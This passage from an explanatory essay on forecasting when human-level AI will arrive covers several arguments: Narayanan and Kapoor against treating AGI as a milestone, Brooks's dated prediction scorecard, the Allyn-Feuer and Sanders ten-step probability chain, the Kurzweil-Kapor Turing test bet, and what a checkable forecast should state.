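3. Whatever AI can do, its economic effects come only as people adopt it, which takes decades.
4. AGI is therefore not a milestone, and a company that announces it gives nobody a reason to change their plans.

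They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. Nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and its use soon helped to end a war. When OpenAI released o3, some commentators thought AGI had arrived and others saw a marginal improvement.

Some opponents of naming a year argue that better definitions wouldn't help. Definitions based on AI's impact, such as outperforming people at most valuable work, describe the state of the world, so researchers can't test in a laboratory whether a system meets them. For example, an AI system can't replace a medical researcher unless people let it run experiments on patients. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to apply because researchers can't easily observe those workings. Definitions based on test scores encourage developers to build systems that do well on the tests but may not be useful.

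They support the third premise with the examples of electricity, computing and the internet, each of which took decades to spread. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%.

The second premise has held up well so far, since people were still arguing in September 2026 about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI. The third is harder to assess because it is also a forecast with a rough date. Anyone who claims that adoption will take decades has to pick a measure of adoption and assume that AI will spread at about the pace of earlier technologies.

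Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they could be wrong if AI speeds up its own development without limit, which could make some of its effects sudden even if wider adoption stayed slow. They want early warning systems for this, but note that definitions of AGI don't capture it. METR found that AI's help caused most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. This makes such warnings more important, but is far from showing that the speed-up has no limit.

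If this argument is sound, forecasters can't give a single date for AGI, but they can still forecast the year of narrower events, such as AI systems doing most of a company's programming or economic growth passing 10%. They would then need several dates, which might be decades apart.

### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks has worked in AI since 1976, and a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He thinks people misjudge how close human-level AI is because they mistake performance for competence, as he argues in his 2015 essay *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*.

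Brooks (2017) explains that people are good at judging one another's general competence from a single performance. A stranger in a foreign city who gives clear directions can probably also explain how to pay for the bus. This works because certain abilities usually go together in people, but they need not in a machine. Anyone who sees a machine do one task and assumes it can do everything a person with that skill could will therefore overestimate it and expect human-level AI too soon.

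His example was software that could correctly label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who wrote that label could also say roughly how far people can throw a Frisbee and whether they can eat one, which the software of 2017 could not do.

Current models can answer such questions, so the example is out of date, but the argument still applies because newer systems are uneven in other ways. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories.

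But uneven abilities can also make people underestimate a machine, because its failure at an easy task is no better evidence about its other abilities than its success at a hard one. In the same essay, Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student after one month of lessons, and that AI was therefore a long way from improving itself. Eight years later, models were completing programming tasks that take professionals hours, while robots still struggled with stairs.

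Brooks has done more than most critics to test his own judgement. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a given year and some "by" a given year. He marked a few "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that his predictions held up pretty well but were "a little too optimistic" overall. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and would build on published work. He counts large language models as that thing, but admits he had no idea in 2018 what it would be. He had also expected conversational systems that keep track of long-term context to be in use by 2025, which he now considers too optimistic.

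In his latest update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), published after late July, he judged seven more predictions ahead of their dates, which left 19 open and none due before 2030. He counted six of the seven as right, all of them "no earlier than" predictions. One was that 50 large American cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. Waymo, the leading operator, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He concedes that the seventh, which predicted more than one tourist flight a week to the edge of space by 2026, was too optimistic.

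Brooks's grading involves some judgement. Since early 2025 he has used a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived early but aren't quite what their promoters promised. Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver, but remote staff sometimes tell them what to do. He wants to count his predictions as accurate in such cases, which protects some of them from apparent counterexamples. He was stricter with himself on the 50 cities, where he agreed to count taxis that get remote help.

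A "no earlier than" prediction is also wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. If Brooks says that something won't happen before 2028, he is right whether it happens in 2029, in 2090 or never. A good score on such predictions shows that other people expected things too soon, but not that he knows when they will happen.

The scorecard is strong evidence that robots and new vehicles take longer to reach the public than their makers promise, but much weaker evidence about how soon AI could do mental work. His remaining AI predictions include a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog, which he expects no earlier than 2048. A system could do most office jobs long before anyone built that robot.

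### Ten steps that must all succeed

In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on the future of AI. One question was how likely it was that, by 2043, people would have AI that could quickly learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The judges' own estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, answered 0.4%. They argued that ten things must all happen, and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

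| Step | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for each human it replaces | 16% | 3.8% |
| People build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
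| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" interprets the contest's definition strictly, so the systems must be in wide use by 2043. It estimates a 1.1% chance of completing the technical steps and a 38% chance of avoiding all five derailments, which multiply to about 0.4%.

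Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer. Even if every step had an 80% chance, the product would be only 11%. They discuss the two natural objections to this method, that the steps may depend on one another and that there may be other routes to the same result.

Dependence between steps can change the answer enormously. Suppose each of ten steps has a 60% chance when considered alone. If they are independent, the chance that all succeed is 0.6%. Now suppose that AI research as a whole is equally likely to go well or badly. When it goes well, each step has a 95% chance, and when it goes badly, 25%. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but the joint chance is about 50 times higher:

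```
independent steps = 0.60^10                        ≈ 0.6%
shared cause      = 0.5 × 0.95^10 + 0.5 × 0.25^10  ≈ 30%
```

Multiplying the probabilities works in both cases if each one is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. In the second case, someone who has seen nine steps succeed should be almost certain that research is going well and give the tenth a probability of about 95%. People who start from the 60% they would give each step alone may not raise it that far.

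Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they made this adjustment. They assume that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's does. They also think success makes some later steps harder, because cheap thinking machines would frighten governments and could provoke countries that expected to lose power.

Whether they adjusted enough depends mainly on how much computation AGI needs. If it needs little, it will be cheap to run and there will be enough chips, so the cost and production steps should succeed or fail together. A reader who expects this might give the cost step 80% and the production step 90%. If that reader also gives the two software steps 90% each and leaves the other estimates unchanged, the product rises to 13%, which is over 30 times the original answer and within the judges' range.

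Alternative routes matter less unless they avoid several steps at once. If there were a second, independent way for AI to learn faster than people, also with a 40% chance, the chance that at least one works would be 64%. That would raise the final answer only from 0.4% to 0.6%. Limiting the forecast to mental work, which removes the step about robots, would raise it from 0.4% to 0.7%, but that is a different forecast because the contest's definition covers nearly all valuable tasks.

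Events since 2023 have tested only parts of the chain:

- On learning, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on most levels of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. But this step is about skills that take people years to learn, and a short game is poor evidence about those.
- On robots, Brooks reported in January 2026 that nobody had demonstrated a home robot that could find its way through clutter and manage even a single step. He expects robot hands to remain far worse than human hands beyond 2036. This supports the view that robots could be a serious obstacle.
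- On chips and power, AI companies have increased their spending on computing several-fold a year, which is encouraging if AGI needs few chips and nearly irrelevant if it needs a billion wafers' worth.
- On derailments, measured AI progress had continued without interruption up to September 2026. Wars, pandemics and depressions still have about 17 years in which to happen.

The cost step lowers the result most, and no event has yet settled it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s and that AGI will probably need an amount within four orders of magnitude of this. They give only a 20% chance that the requirement falls outside that range. Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, is below the range. Early systems might need far more than that, but the forecast of a less than 1% chance by 2043 depends heavily on an estimate of the brain's computation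 at least 100,000 times higher than his.

### Why uncertainty doesn't mean a late date

People often have to act before anyone can settle these arguments, and their actions depend on some estimate even if they refuse to state one. Narayanan and Kapoor advise businesses to take a long view and not rush to adopt unfinished AI products. That is good advice if adoption takes decades, but could be bad advice if it takes three years.

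The estimate needn't be precise. Suppose a government can spend $100 million on preparations that would prevent a $2 billion loss if human-level AI arrived by 2043. The preparations are worth the money if the chance is above 5%. All the contest judges would approve them, even though their estimates differ by 35 percentage points, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would not. Officials would need to decide whether the chance is above 5%, but they wouldn't need to choose a year.

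In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander criticizes a common way of avoiding the estimate. The fallacy is to argue that everything will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen on the dangers of AI, but he says people had reasoned the same way about dates for years, assuming AGI was far away because they had no idea when it would come. He points out that "sometimes the answer turns out to be 'soon'" when nobody knows when something will happen.

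Armstrong and Sotala recommended dramatically increasing the uncertainty in every AI date. Doing this around a fixed median raises the probability of an early arrival. For example, two forecasters might both give 2050 as their median, with probabilities that follow a bell curve. One thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that human-level AI will arrive within 5 years of 2050, and the other gives the same chance of arrival within 10 years of it. The first forecaster then puts the chance of arrival before 2040 at 2%, and the second puts it at 16%.

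Uncertainty doesn't favour an early date either, because the less confident forecaster also gives a 16% chance to dates after 2060. Alexander's point rebuts the idea that ignorance is a reason to expect a long wait, but it doesn't support naming 2030 without evidence.

The two forecasters would look identical if they published only the year 2050. Their full distributions show that they disagree about the 2030s, which matters to anyone planning for that decade. A conditional forecast can be even more informative because it states what the date depends on. For example, Kokotajlo's group expects AI better than the best human researchers in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. If companies do slow down and 2027 passes without such an AI, the forecast will be neither refuted nor confirmed.

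### A bet with agreed rules

Forecasters can also agree in advance on how to decide who was right. Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002) is a $20,000 wager between Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. Kapor predicted that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) presents the bet's rules, which leave the detailed procedures to a committee. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes the requirement for at least three trials, each with a set of interviews followed by a vote of the judges. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

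These rules have already prevented a false result. In 2014 some people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil stood to win his bet with Kapor if a computer passed, but according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking and published a transcript of his conversation with it. The program hadn't taken the test the two men had agreed on. Neither had GPT-4.5 when it succeeded in five-minute conversations in 2025, so that result didn't decide the bet either.

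Agreed rules also let other people forecast the result. Barnett (2020) posted the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* on Metaculus. In October 2025, 525 forecasters there gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass. It is still somewhat uncertain how hard the test will be, since the committee has a say in the procedures.

The rules of Kurzweil and Kapor's bet are clear, but its result may have little to do with human-level AI. Kurzweil could win in 2029 with a system that seems human in conversation but can't do ordinary office work, and Kapor could win because nobody entered a suitable system, even if AI were already doing most jobs.

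A bet can use criteria closer to useful work. In 2022 Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on AGI based on tasks such as converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. Wadhwa matched the stake and other experts raised the total to $500,000, but Musk didn't reply (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Success at those tasks would be better evidence of a machine's abilities than a conversation, but it still wouldn't show whether the machine could do a whole job.

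### What a checkable forecast should state

To make a date checkable without betting on it, a forecaster should state at least the event, the measure, the threshold, the trend, and an observation that would change their mind. The example below uses Kokotajlo's definition of an automated coder and his threshold of one working year. It starts from the 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR reported for an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026.

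| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software |
| Measure | METR's 80% time horizon, with the set of tasks and the harness specified |
| Threshold | 2,000 hours |
| Trend | Doubling every four months, which reaches the threshold in mid-2029 |
| Observation that would change the forecast | A best horizon below 100 hours in May 2028 |

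The final row follows from the trend. After two years of doubling every four months, the horizon should be about 200 hours. If it doubled every five and a half months instead, it would be about 64 hours, and the threshold date would move to the summer of 2030. A reading below 100 hours would favour the slower rate, provided METR had enough long tasks to measure it.

The forecaster should also explain why the trend will last. Brooks used to show sponsors how the storage on a $400 iPod had doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Another ten years at that rate would have given 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Growth stopped once an iPod could hold almost anyone's music collection, because customers had no use for more.

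A slow trend would change only the date, so the forecaster also needs to state what would show that the threshold was wrong. In this example, the threshold would be wrong if AI reached a horizon of 2,000 hours and the leading companies still needed their engineers, or if the companies stopped needing them at a horizon of only 200 hours.
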